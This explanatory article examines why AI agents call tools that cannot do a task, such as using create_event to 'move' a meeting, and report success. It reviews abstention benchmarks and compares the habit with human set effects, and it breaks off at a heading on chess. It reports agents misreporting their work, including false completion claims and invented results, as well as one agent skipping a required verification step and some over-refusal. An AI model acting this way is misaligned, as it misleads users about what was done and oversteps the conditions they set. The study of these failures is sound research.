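# Why AI agents use tools that do not fit the task instead of declining

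## What does it mean for an agent to force a tool onto a task?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. The tools are ordinary software, such as a calendar search, a database query, or a function that sends email. A language model on its own only produces text, so an agent can change things in the world only through its tools, and its list of tools limits what it can do. Users often do not know that limit and ask for something just beyond it. A careful agent tells them so, but another may run the closest tool it has and present the result as if it had done the task. Forced misuse occurs when an agent calls a tool that cannot do the task and does not tell the user that the tool does not fit.

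### How a tool call works

Suppose a user writes to an agent with access to a work calendar: "Move Thursday's budget meeting from 2 pm to 4 pm." The harness, the software around the model, passes the request to the model with a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a short description and an input format. *Tool use (function calling)*, part of Anthropic's manual for its Claude models, includes a sample entry named `get_weather`, with the description "Get the current weather in a given location" and one required input, a city and state. The calendar agent has no tool for updating an event. It has only `search_events`, which finds events by date or title, and `create_event`, which adds an event with a title, a date and a time.

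The model then writes a call, which is a structured piece of text with the tool's name and the input values. The harness picks out the call, runs the code behind the tool, and sends the output back to the model as more text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a loop. The harness keeps running tools as long as the model keeps writing calls, and the loop normally ends when the model writes its final answer. In the example, the agent calls `search_events`, reads that the budget meeting is on Thursday at 2 pm, and has to decide what to do next.

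Anthropic points out that when a developer writes a tool, the model receives the tool's description and result but never its code. The model has to judge what the tool can do from a few lines of text. The loop also doesn't check whether a call serves the user's request. If the agent calls `create_event` for a budget meeting on Thursday at 4 pm, the call succeeds without an error message, and the harness accurately confirms that the event now exists. For this request, `create_event` is a near-miss tool, one that resembles the tool the task needs but cannot do what the user asked.

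### Five ways the request can end

| Outcome | What the agent does | Calendar afterwards | What the agent tells the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Calls `create_event` for 4 pm | Meetings at 2 pm and 4 pm | The meeting has moved |
| Invented tool | Calls `update_event`, which is not on the list | Unchanged | Depends on how it handles the error |
| Legitimate substitute (needs a `delete_event` tool on the list) | Creates the 4 pm event, then deletes the old one | One meeting, at 4 pm | The meeting has moved, as a new event |
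| Partial job | Calls `create_event` for 4 pm | Meetings at 2 pm and 4 pm | The new event exists; the user must delete the old one |
| Declining | Changes nothing | Unchanged | It cannot change existing events; how should it proceed? |

The duplicate and the partial job leave the calendar in the same state, but only the duplicate is forced misuse, because the agent doesn't tell the user that the old entry is still there. The user finds out when half the team is in a meeting room at 2 pm. In the partial job, the agent tells the user, who can then delete the entry in ten seconds.

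*CRITICTOOL* (2025), a test of how models handle errors in tool calling, distinguishes choosing an existing but unsuitable tool (a "tool selection error") from calling one that does not exist (a "tool hallucination error"). The harness usually catches a call to a nonexistent tool because there is no code to run under that name. An agent that calls an invented `update_event` gets an error and can reconsider, while an agent that calls the unsuitable `create_event` gets a success message.

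*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) gives definitions that help explain why `create_event` is so tempting, using almost the same request, moving a dentist appointment to 4 pm. Each tool has a set R of facts it needs before it can run and a set E of facts it produces. Let s be the facts the agent has so far and g the goal. A tool is *relevant* if its name or description is close in meaning to the request. It is *executable* if the agent already has every fact the tool needs (R ⊆ s). It is *causally sufficient* if it is executable and also lies on a path of calls whose combined effects, added to s, include g. `create_event` is relevant because it concerns calendar events, and executable because the agent knows the title, date and time. It is not causally sufficient, because it produces a new event and the goal is to change an existing one. In the paper's example, the agent only had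 to pick `update_event`, which was on the list. If that tool is removed, no path to the goal remains, but `create_event` is still as relevant and executable as before.

Real agents have done this in tests. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of tasks in which a single change turns a task the agent should do into one it should decline. In one pair, set in a university's financial-aid portal, the change removed the tool that reads a student's application. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash called other tools and reported their conclusions as if they had read the application. Gemini 3 Flash told the user that the application details showed no sign of a posted payment schedule, although the tool it had called returns only data on whether exemptions are consistent. Five other models declined to substitute another tool.

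Liu and colleagues set a strict standard for declining. The agent must explicitly refuse or ask a question, and it must not have made the call that changes things. Stopping silently does not count, and neither does acting first and hedging afterwards. They also describe a case between forced misuse and honest partial work, in which an agent found that it had no word-counting tool, told the user, and then carried out the later steps anyway. The disclosure was accurate, but the agent still acted on a step it had not been able to do. Disclosure is enough only when the completed part is useful and safe without the missing part.

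### When improvising is right

An agent that declined whenever the obvious tool was missing would be close to useless. If the calendar list had included `delete_event`, refusing to move the meeting would have been over-refusal, which means declining a task that the available tools could have done. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a test of agents on long, realistic tasks, records that a model may fail in this way when its first attempt doesn't work, by not trying an indirect method even though it has the tools for one. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) rates switching to a valid substitute as the best response to a broken tool, ahead of refusing, and distinguishes this from switching to an unsuitable tool. Liu and colleagues likewise expect an agent to work around a broken `forward_email` by reading the original message and sending its contents with `send_email`.

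Whether a substitute tool is legitimate depends largely on how one states the goal. If the goal is the operation itself ("update this event"), only an updating tool will do. But most users want a result, in this case one budget meeting on Thursday at 4 pm and not at 2 pm, which the agent can also produce by creating a new event and deleting the old one. This may lose things the user cares about, such as the invitees' replies or the notes attached to the old event, and the agent should mention that.

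Sometimes the user does care how a task is done. In another case from Liu and colleagues, the instruction was to cancel a booking only if verification of the traveller succeeded, but the verification tool returned only errors. Claude Opus 4.7 instead confirmed the traveller's identity from the user's account record and cancelled the booking. GPT-5 tried the verification tool four times and then refused. The researchers count Claude's response as a failure, though they grant that it met the purpose of the check. Their judgment seems right for a cancellation that the user had made conditional on the check, but some users might well have been grateful for what Claude did.

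Proving that no substitute tool exists is hard, even for people who design tests around it. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) creates impossible tasks by removing the tools that successful runs had in common, and it treats a task as impossible only if no remaining tool can complete it. When the researchers checked samples of these tasks, between 93% and 96% in each dataset met that condition. The rest could still be completed with the remaining tools. Forced misuse is therefore a fault because the tool does not do what the user asked and the agent does not say so, not because the agent improvised.

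### Errors that look similar

A user might easily say that an agent forced a tool onto a task when it had made a different mistake. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, lists an error that matches the misfit half of the definition, in which the agent "selects a tool that cannot perform the function the task requires". It lists using the right tool badly and misreading a tool's output as separate errors. *SING* (2026) has another category for picking the wrong tool when the correct one was available. That differs from the budget meeting example, where none of the available tools would have solved the problem.

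Calling a tool when none is needed is wasteful more than it is a misfit, because the tool still does what the agent wanted. For example, an agent might search the calendar to work out how long a meeting from 2 pm to 3:30 pm lasts. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that models made an average of 0.93 tool calls on simple problems, and *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also found that overuse was the default. Needless calls can do harm by filling the model's context with material it then has to read past.

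An agent can also call the right tool and believe a wrong answer. For example, `search_events` might return the wrong Thursday. In an example from *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a tool returns a plausible sales figure attached to the wrong store, although the source table has the correct one. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested this trust by corrupting tool outputs. Some models that could solve 85% to 94% of problems unaided still adopted the corrupted result on roughly half of the problems they would otherwise have got right. One planted search result gave "11" as the name of the German chancellor, and agents accepted unrelated answers of this sort in more than a tenth of runs. In these cases, the error is in the tool's output. `create_event`, by contrast, works as described, so checking its output would reveal no mistakes.

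The error closest to forced misuse is claiming an action that no tool performed. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) gives a definition that a program can check, under which the agent obtained no tool output but its answer asserts an action or result that could only have come from a tool. Gemini 3 Flash did this in a disaster-relief task from Liu and colleagues. It made no tool calls, yet reported 1,200 units of bottled water, 450 medical kits and the number of a request it had never submitted. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition that includes offering an action, such as a booking, that no available tool could carry out. Among users' accounts of agents going wrong, *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 in which the agent misreported what it had done and 204 in which it misdescribed its own tools or capabilities. According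 to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores its models for "false completion claims", and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it has seen in coding work.

The two errors can follow one another in a single run. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a Pay button, reported a confirmation message that had never appeared, and then created real calendar events from reservation details it had never seen. A program can detect a claim with no call behind it by comparing the claim with the log of the run. Forced misuse is harder to detect because the log shows a real call that succeeded, so a checker has to compare what the tool did with what the user asked for. *HINTBench* (2026) has one label for choosing an unsupported tool and another for reporting success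 after a tool has returned a failure or an unclear result. The duplicate meeting fits only the first label, because `create_event` returned no failure.

### When to call and when to decline

Agents are often unsure whether a tool will do the job, and a simple calculation shows how sure they ought to be. Let p be the probability that the tool works for this task. A success is worth b to the user, a wrong call costs c, and declining is worth d. The value of d is usually small but above zero, because a user who learns early that the agent cannot help can do the job another way. On average a call is worth pb − (1 − p)c. It beats declining when

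pb − (1 − p)c > d, which rearranges to p > (c + d) / (b + c).

With b = 10, c = 10 and d = 2, the threshold is 12/20, or 0.6. An agent that is 80% sure of its tool should go ahead, since the call is worth 8 − 2 = 6 on average and declining is worth only 2. If the action is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and c is 90, the threshold rises to 92/100, or 0.92. An agent that is 80% sure should now decline, because the call is worth 8 − 18 = −10 on average.

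This reasoning predates language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, applied it to LookOut, a calendar assistant that read a user's incoming email and offered to schedule the meetings mentioned there. Horvitz's p was the probability that the user wanted an appointment at all, whereas for the budget meeting the user's wish is clear and the doubt is about the tool. He also let the value of doing nothing depend on whether the user had wanted help. If that value is d in both cases, his threshold reduces to the one above. Horvitz then added a third option, asking the user, which splits the threshold in two. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

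A good question also raises the threshold for calling a tool under the simpler rule, which counts asking as a form of declining. If the calendar agent replies that it can create a 4 pm event but the user would have to delete the old one, the user has most of what they need to solve the problem. If d is therefore 6 instead of 2, the threshold for calling without asking rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Candour after a call lowers the threshold by reducing c. Reporting a wrong call plainly might reduce c from 10 to 2, and with d back at 2, the threshold drops to 4/12, or about 0.33. An agent that reliably says what it did can therefore try calls it is less sure of, at least where the user can undo the result.

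`create_event` cannot move an event on its own, so p is practically zero, and with any of the values above the agent should decline or offer the partial job rather than create a duplicate meeting. An agent that makes the call and reports success either has greatly overestimated p or is acting on values of c and d that differ from the user's. Training could cause the second problem. If the training score neither penalizes wrong calls nor rewards declining, c and d are both zero, and so is the threshold.

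## How often do agents do this, and do more capable ones do it less?

An agent that calls tools too readily will complete most of the tasks it should do, but it will also attempt many it should decline, so a test has to include both kinds of task. Liu and colleagues designed their pairs of tasks to do this and ran 17 models on them.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one change

The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair run in the same simulated software, which typically offers about a dozen tools, but the second has a change that means the agent should decline it. The change may leave out a detail, make the instruction ambiguous or contradictory, raise the stakes without any sign that the user has thought about them, break a tool, or put conflicting records or a warning in the data. In 34 pairs, labelled "insufficient tools", the change removes a tool that the task needs.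 In one, the user asks the agent to verify that resources are available and then submit a single allocation request for the East region. The second version has the same instruction, but no tool that can do the verification.

Two checks determine whether the agent passes. A program searches the log for critical calls, the ones that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file. GPT-5.4 then reads the agent's final reply, without seeing the log, and judges whether the agent declined. On the second task of a pair, the agent passes only if it did not make the critical call and it declined or asked a question in its reply. If the user wanted only information, there is no critical call, so the result depends only on the reply. Three of the researchers labelled 200 replies, and GPT-5.4's labels differed from the majority label on four. An agent must pass both tasks to get a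 pair right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

The top two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, got both halves right in 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs. GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. On average, the 17 models acted on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and abstained on 59.1% of those they should have declined. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted when it should in 90.5% of cases and abstained when it should in 65.4%. Opus 4.7 acted when it should in 76.5% and abstained when it should in 79.0%, and was the only model that was better at declining than at acting.

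The models did not decline more readily when an error would be more serious, though they should have. Counting only pairs whose first task they had solved, they declined 57.2% of the time when the task would change something and 58.6% of the time when the user only wanted information.

Missing tools were the easiest of the eight kinds of change. The models got both halves right in about 67% of those pairs, compared with 28% when records conflicted. When they had solved the version with the tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always declined the version without it, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o declined less than half the time. The average across all 17 models was 78%. In the other 22%, the agent solved the task with the tool but failed to decline without it. This is the study's closest figure to a rate of forced misuse, though it also includes invented answers and agents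 that stopped without explaining why.

The study reports these outcomes separately only for all eight kinds of change combined, not for missing tools alone. In 19.7% of the runs where the agent should have declined, it went ahead without objecting. In 2.6%, it made the critical call and then claimed to have held back. In another 17.8%, it left out the critical call but never told the user that anything was wrong. Some runs in this last group could still be forced misuse, because the program checks only for calls to the critical tools on its list. It would miss an agent that used a near-miss tool instead and reported success.

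Small differences between models mean little in these results, because each model attempted each task once and the margin of error on a model's paired score is about 5.5 points either way. When the researchers ran the whole test three times in total with GPT-5.5, its result changed at least once on 16.2% of the tasks it should have declined. The harness also affects the results. Opus 4.7 abstained correctly in 79.0% of cases in Anthropic's own harness and 92.2% in OpenClaw, where it also completed fewer of the tasks it should have done.

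### Tasks made impossible on purpose

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, a study from the University of Edinburgh, covers only missing tools and reports much worse results. Its method, FeasiGen, starts with 2,327 tasks from four existing datasets. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempted them, and the researchers kept the tasks that all three had solved with at least one tool in common, then removed the common tools. If every successful run used a tool, the task is probably impossible without it. This left 1,036 infeasible tasks.

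The prompt told each model to check before starting whether the available tools could complete the task. If they could not, the model was to reply only with STOP and the name of what was missing. The prompt also prohibited using unrelated tools as a workaround or answering from the model's own knowledge.

Even with this prompt, the nine models tested wrongly continued in 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model) of cases, averaged over the four datasets. The highest rate on a single dataset was 99.1%, for DeepSeek V4 Flash on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Runs in which the agent wrongly continued used two to five times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as runs in which it stopped.

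Some of the agents that continued were right to do so. Two annotators checked 283 of the tasks and, after discussing their disagreements, rejected 15 as wrongly labelled. In eight of the 15, a remaining tool could do the missing tool's job. One task had lost its dictionary, for example, but still had a wiki and a search engine. An agent that used a legitimate substitute like this would count as having failed. In two others, the user's message already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up, such as a user ID. The annotators recorded no clear reason for rejecting the remaining five. Errors of this size can't explain the results, though, because even if GPT-5.5 had continued on every mislabelled task, that would account for only about five of its 23.5 points.

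It is less clear what the agents did when they continued. The researchers examined 100 runs in which, by their account, an agent completed an impossible task correctly. In 91 of them, the agent answered directly, without calling any of the required tools. The researchers suspect that the models had memorized answers from these public datasets during training. But the paper's counts of impossible tasks completed correctly are identical to its counts of wrong continuations for all nine models, so the 100 runs may be a sample of wrong continuations in general, whether or not the answer was correct. If so, most wrong continuations were direct answers, and forced misuse probably accounted for fewer of them.

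### Why the two studies report different rates

The headline figures make the studies look contradictory, but they agree fairly well on the three models that both of them tested.

| Model | Liu and colleagues: failed to decline when a tool was missing | *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*: wrongly continued, average | Lowest and highest of the four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.3% | 24.3% | 15.2% and 31.0% |
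| GPT-5.5 | 22.2% | 23.5% | 13.0% and 35.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.8% | 54.6% | 28.8% and 93.5% |

The first column counts a pair only if the model had solved the other half. That makes the comparison reasonably fair for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because both had also solved the original version of every Edinburgh task. In both studies, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed about twice as often as the other two models. Part of the difference between the studies' headline figures therefore comes from which models they tested. Five of the nine models in the Edinburgh study were Qwen models, which continued in 44.7% to 73.9% of cases, and the study tested none of the three models that always declined in the other study.

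The prompts also differed, but the difference should have improved the Edinburgh results. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of prompt separately by adding a clause that told the agent to verify that its tools could achieve the request, and never to substitute a different tool for a required one. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of correct abstention rose from 44.0% to 75.1%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 43.0% to 67.0%. The clause did more harm than good for Opus 4.7, which was already cautious. The model abstained correctly more often, but it also abstained on 40.7% of the tasks it should have done, up from 18.8%, and its paired score fell from 59.1% to 51.2%. Since a prompt can change the rates this much, something else must have made the Edinburgh tasks harder.

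One possible explanation for the difference between the studies is that the missing tool was easier to notice in Liu and colleagues' tasks. Some of their instructions name the step that the missing tool performed. The instructions for the disaster-relief task, for instance, required the agent to call the verification tool before submitting anything, so an agent that read its list of tools could easily see that this one was absent. The Edinburgh tasks began as ordinary requests from existing datasets, and the remaining tools could be very similar to the missing one, as with the wiki and the dictionary. An agent is probably more likely to use a tool that looks nearly right. Neither study measured how similar the remaining tools were, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

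The length of the task may also matter. The Edinburgh researchers suggest that τ-bench was hard because it involves long chains of dependent calls and several turns of conversation. An agent could do much useful work there before reaching the step it had no tool for. Liu and colleagues' tasks are mostly short, with a median of three calls in the correct plan. But length can't be the only factor, because GPT-OSS 120B wrongly continued in only 25.2% of the τ-bench tasks, about the same as its average.

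Finally, the studies count declining differently. In the Edinburgh study, an agent had to write STOP or an equivalent phrase, and any other ending counted as continuing. Liu and colleagues also accepted a clarifying question, or a reply that completed the safe parts of the task and flagged the rest. Stopping without saying so counted as failure in both studies, which makes a large difference for some models. If Liu and colleagues had counted omitting the critical call as declining, Kimi K2.5's rate of correct abstention would have risen from 52.1% to 90.6%.

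### When none of the tools is relevant

A well-known leaderboard has included a much simpler test for some time. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) set out to provide the standard benchmark that function calling had lacked. In the leaderboard's irrelevance test, a model receives a request along with tools that have nothing to do with it. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, the model passes if it says the tools are irrelevant or replies in text without calling any of them.

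In that paper's April 2026 results, leading models passed 80.2% of the time on average and open-source models 62.5%. Leading models therefore called an irrelevant tool in about one case in five, and open-source models in more than one in three. These rates are surprisingly high for tools that don't resemble what the user needs. A comparable error would be the calendar agent responding to a request for a lasagne recipe by searching for events with "lasagne" in the title.

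The test is a poor measure of forced misuse. It scores whether the model made a call and ignores whether its reply was true, so a model that replied "I've moved your meeting" without calling anything would pass. It also uses irrelevant tools rather than near-miss ones, so a good score doesn't show that a model would avoid calling `create_event` when it needed `update_event`. Irrelevance also counts for little in the ranking. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a page that tracks the leaderboard, it makes up 10% of the overall score in the current version, where the best model had 77.5 in October 2026.

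### Do more capable models decline more reliably?

More capable agents don't consistently do this less. Liu and colleagues found almost no relation between whether a model could do a task and whether it declined the altered version, as it should have. Within each model, the correlation between the two averaged −0.10, where zero means no relation. In 16 pairs of tasks, at least 16 of the 17 models could do the original, but at most one declined the altered version.

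The Edinburgh results suggest the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved the largest share of the original tasks, 59.6%, but continued on more than half of the impossible ones. GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5.5 solved the fewest original tasks and were the best at stopping. They may also have stopped on some tasks that they could have solved.

Comparisons of older and newer models from the same company give mixed results. The figures below come from Liu and colleagues, and the last column again counts only pairs in which the model had solved the other half.

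| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both halves right | Declined when a tool was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 69.8% | 49.6% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.4% | 52.1% | 41.4% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 42.8% | 36.9% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 100% |

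GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5 at acting but worse at abstaining, and the same was true of DeepSeek V4 Pro compared with V3.2. DeepSeek's newer model declined most on high-stakes requests and on tasks with a missing tool. With only 34 such pairs, one pair moves the rate by three points or more, but one or two tasks can't explain a fall of 28 points. OpenAI's models did not change steadily from version to version either, since GPT-5.1 declined in only 46.4% of these cases. Google's newer model improved a great deal, but the comparison mixes size with age because Flash is the smaller, cheaper line and Pro the larger one. The same is true of Anthropic's models, where correct abstention rose by 13 points from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7.

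A model might abstain less because it has become worse at recognizing when to decline, or because it now needs a stronger reason to do so. Liu and colleagues separated the two with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception. Let H be the share of tasks a model should decline and does decline, and F the share of tasks it should do but declines. The function z converts each share to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

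d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means the model is better at distinguishing tasks it should decline from tasks it should do. A positive c means it leans towards acting, and a c of zero means it leans neither way. Opus 4.7 has a d′ of 1.73 and a c of 0.01, which corresponds to declining about 80% of the tasks it should decline and 19% of those it should do. GPT-5.5 has a d′ of 1.78 and a c of 0.47, which corresponds to declining about 66% and 9% respectively. The two models distinguish the tasks about equally well, but GPT-5.5 leans more towards acting.

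DeepSeek's newer model distinguished the tasks about as well as its older one (d′ rose from 1.27 to 1.32) but was more inclined to act (c rose from 0.49 to 0.76). From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, d′ rose from 1.39 to 1.78 and c from 0.04 to 0.47, so OpenAI's newer model was both better at distinguishing the tasks and more inclined to act. Greater capability may well help a model recognize a task it should decline, but whether it then declines also depends on its threshold for acting, which fell in both families.

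Larger models don't consistently do better either. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, the rate of wrong continuation fell from 73.9% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 44.7% for the largest, although the 27-billion-parameter model did better than two larger ones. Among Llama 3.1 models, the rate rose by 29.3% from the 70-billion-parameter version to the 405-billion-parameter version, which tended to keep trying alternatives or offer partial answers instead of stopping. The researchers conclude that how a model family is trained matters more than the number of parameters.

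Turning on reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem in text before answering, lowered wrong continuation in two of the three Qwen3.5 models tested. It fell from 75.7% to 61.1% in the model with 35 billion parameters and from 72.4% to 57.8% in the one with 122 billion, but rose from 40.0% to 44.7% in the largest. These figures contradict the paper's introduction, which calls the benefit consistent. Almost all of the increase came from one dataset, StableToolBench, where the largest model tended to suggest outside services the user could try when reasoning was on and gave a short refusal when it was off. Suggesting another service can be honest, so the scoring rule may have caused part of the increase.

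The newest models in either study are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Stronger models won't necessarily decline more reliably, since GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro acted correctly on more tasks than their predecessors but abstained correctly on fewer.

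## Why do people keep using a method that no longer fits?

Psychologists have found a similar habit in people. After solving several problems one way, people often keep using that method when a better one exists, and sometimes even when the original no longer works. Psychologists call this the set effect, or Einstellung, the German word that early researchers used. The best-known evidence comes from a water jar puzzle that the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942.

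### The water jars

The solver has to measure out a given amount of water using three unmarked jars, A, B and C. They know how much each jar holds and can use as much water as they need. In one practice problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is 100. The solver fills B, then pours off enough to fill A once and C twice, leaving 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units. The same method, B − A − 2C, solves all the practice problems. The solver then gets two new kinds of problem.

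| Problem | Jars A, B, C | Goal | B − A − 2C gives | A shorter route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | Neither A + C nor A − C works |
| Critical | 15, 39, 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C = 18 |
| Extinction | 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C = 25 |

The practised method solves a critical problem, but in more steps than necessary. It gives the wrong amount on the extinction problem, so the solver has to find another method. The extinction problem is therefore more like the situation of an agent without the right tool, although the solver does have a correct method to find.

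*Einstellungs-Effekte* (Luchins and Luchins, 1996) compared the 1942 results with those of students about 50 years later. The earlier group was 79 Brooklyn College students who were still using the long, practised method at the end of the practice problems. They used it in 82% of their answers to the first two critical problems, and 56% of them failed the extinction problem. After that problem, they still used the long method in 64% of their answers to two more critical problems.

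The effect was much weaker in the later students. Among 54 selected in the same way, 14% failed the extinction problem, and only 23% of answers to the last two critical problems used the long method. Luchins and his co-author, Edith Luchins, suggest three possible reasons: more of the later students were studying technical subjects, schools no longer favored drill as much, and some students may have read about the puzzle in a textbook.

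People can fail the extinction problem in different ways. One person might write down B − A − 2C without doing the sum, which gives 42 instead of the required 25. Another might run out of time, and a third might say that the problem has no solution. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) reports that many of Luchins's participants said it had no solution, although people who had skipped the practice problems solved it easily. Only the first failure resembles forced misuse. The third is closer to over-refusal, because the jars could have produced the right amount. Luchins and Luchins report a single failure rate of 56%, so we can't tell how many students forced the old method onto the problem.

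### Practice, time and stress

Luchins thought that practice problems after the first made no difference, but he never tested this systematically. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested it with 81 undergraduates divided into six groups.

| Practice problems | Solved the extinction problem | Took the short route on both early critical problems | Took the short route on both later critical problems |
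|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 89% | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 20 | 75% | 12% | 38% |
| 40 | 43% | 7% | 29% |

After a single practice problem, most people missed the short route. It took far more practice, 40 problems, before more than half of a group failed the extinction problem, which the practiced method could not solve. In the group with ten practice problems, nobody took the short route on both early critical problems, yet everybody solved the extinction problem. These students kept a clumsy method while it worked and dropped it when it failed. The groups averaged fewer than 14 people, so the individual percentages are rough, and the trend on the extinction problem only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). Still, the results suggest that sticking with an inferior method is a different problem from sticking with a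 useless one, and much more common.

Pressure makes people more likely to keep using a method that no longer fits. In their 1959 book *Rigidity of Behavior*, Luchins and Luchins described giving the jar problems to schoolchildren as a stressful speed test. The experimenters told the children that the principal and teachers would review their results and that the test would affect their grades, and remarked during the test that younger children had been faster. Some of the children cried. Only three of the 98 solved the extinction problem, which the practiced method could not solve but a simpler one could. That is a failure rate of 97%, compared with 58% under ordinary conditions.

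That experiment combined a time limit with threats and humiliation, so it can't show how much harm the time limit did. A few extra failures may also have come from children who ran out of time. Other studies separate the causes better. Shulman's 1951 master's thesis, *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, describes an experiment in which the psychologist Milton Rokeach varied only how long people had to wait between seeing a problem and writing their answer. The groups with the least time to think were the most rigid. In the 1996 study, one of 18 students failed the extinction problem with 150 seconds per problem, and four of 18 failed with 100 seconds. That difference is in the same direction, but it is only three students.

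Stress without a deadline also has an effect. Shulman reports that Robert Harris, in a 1950 doctoral thesis, put students under stress by criticizing them, giving them an unsolvable problem, or telling them that they had neurotic tendencies. The stressed students used the old method on the critical problem no more often than the others did, but they took longer to find the new method on the extinction problem. Stress apparently made the old method harder to abandon without making it more attractive in the first place. In another 1950 study, Richard Christie found that frustrated participants tried the old method on the extinction problem significantly more often. Of these measures, Christie's count comes closest to forced misuse, though someone who tries a method and sees it fail has not yet presented it as the answer.

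The 1959 book reports no statistically significant relationship between children's IQ and the set effect. IQs ranged from 51 to 160 among children who showed the effect and from 75 to 155 among those who didn't.

### When sticking with a method is sensible

Shulman objected to using the water jar problems as a test of rigidity. A practised solver can apply B − A − 2C in a few seconds, and looking for a shorter method would probably take more time than the shorter method would save. Continuing with the old method on the critical problems may therefore be reasonable.

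Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, developed this idea into a mathematical model and found that it could explain all the effects in Luchins's 1942 data, including those of warnings and time pressure. The model assumes that people start with a preference for certain methods and adjust it to get the best result in the time they have. Models of this family usually take a form like

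π(a) ∝ p(a) · e^(βu(a)).

Here p(a) is how strongly the solver prefers method a before looking closely at the problem, u(a) is how well that method would work, and π(a) is the probability that the solver ends up using it. The number β is how much thinking the solver can do. When β is zero, the solver follows its prior preference alone, and as β grows, u(a) has more influence on the choice.

Suppose that after practice, the solver's preference is 0.95 for the old method and 0.05 for the short one. Both methods work on a critical problem, so the old one is worth 0.9 and the short one 1. With β = 5, the solver chooses the short method only about 8% of the time. On the extinction problem, the old method is worth 0, and the solver chooses the short one about 89% of the time. These invented numbers produce much the same pattern as the group with ten practice problems. If time pressure reduces β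 to 1, the solver gets the extinction problem right only about 13% of the time.

The calculation depends on the solver noticing that the old method is worth nothing. With water jars this is easy to check, because 76 − 28 − 6 is 42, not 25. If the solver skips the sum, or if the result looks fine, the old method keeps its value of 0.9 and the solver keeps using it, however much time there is. When an agent calls `create_event` to move a meeting, the result looks fine because the tool reports success.

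### Missing a use that exists

People can hold on to an idea of what an object is for, just as Luchins's participants held on to a procedure. Psychologists call this functional fixedness. The standard example is the candle problem, which the German psychologist Karl Duncker described in 1935. Participants must attach a candle to a wall using some matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall, and fix the candle on top with melted wax. Participants found this very hard. According to *Expectation Violation in Political Decision Making*, Duncker thought they were fixated on the objects' usual functions. They saw the box as a container and didn't think of using it as a shelf.

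One piece of evidence for this explanation is that people do better when the box is empty at the start, as German and Defeyter (2000) explain in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*. The objects are the same, but nobody has just seen the box used as a container. Using a similar task, German and Defeyter found fixedness in six- and seven-year-olds but not in younger children. Children apparently have to learn what a box is for before that knowledge can hinder them.

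Functional fixedness and forced misuse both involve a mistaken idea of what a tool can do, but the mistakes are nearly opposite. Duncker's participants overlooked a use for the box, whereas an agent that uses `create_event` to move a meeting assumes the tool can do something it can't. An agent with both `create_event` and `delete_event` could move the meeting by using them together. Functional fixedness would make it decline, because moving meetings is not the usual purpose of either tool, so it predicts over-refusal rather than forced misuse.

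The two mistakes can still occur together, because overlooking the right use of one object can lead someone to misuse another. For example, a participant who never thinks of using the box as a shelf might try to pin the candle itself to the wall with a tack that is too short. The candle problem tests only whether people overlook a use, and research on false affordances, the uses that an object seems to offer but doesn't, is a better guide to why people misuse objects.

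### Chess players and the familiar move

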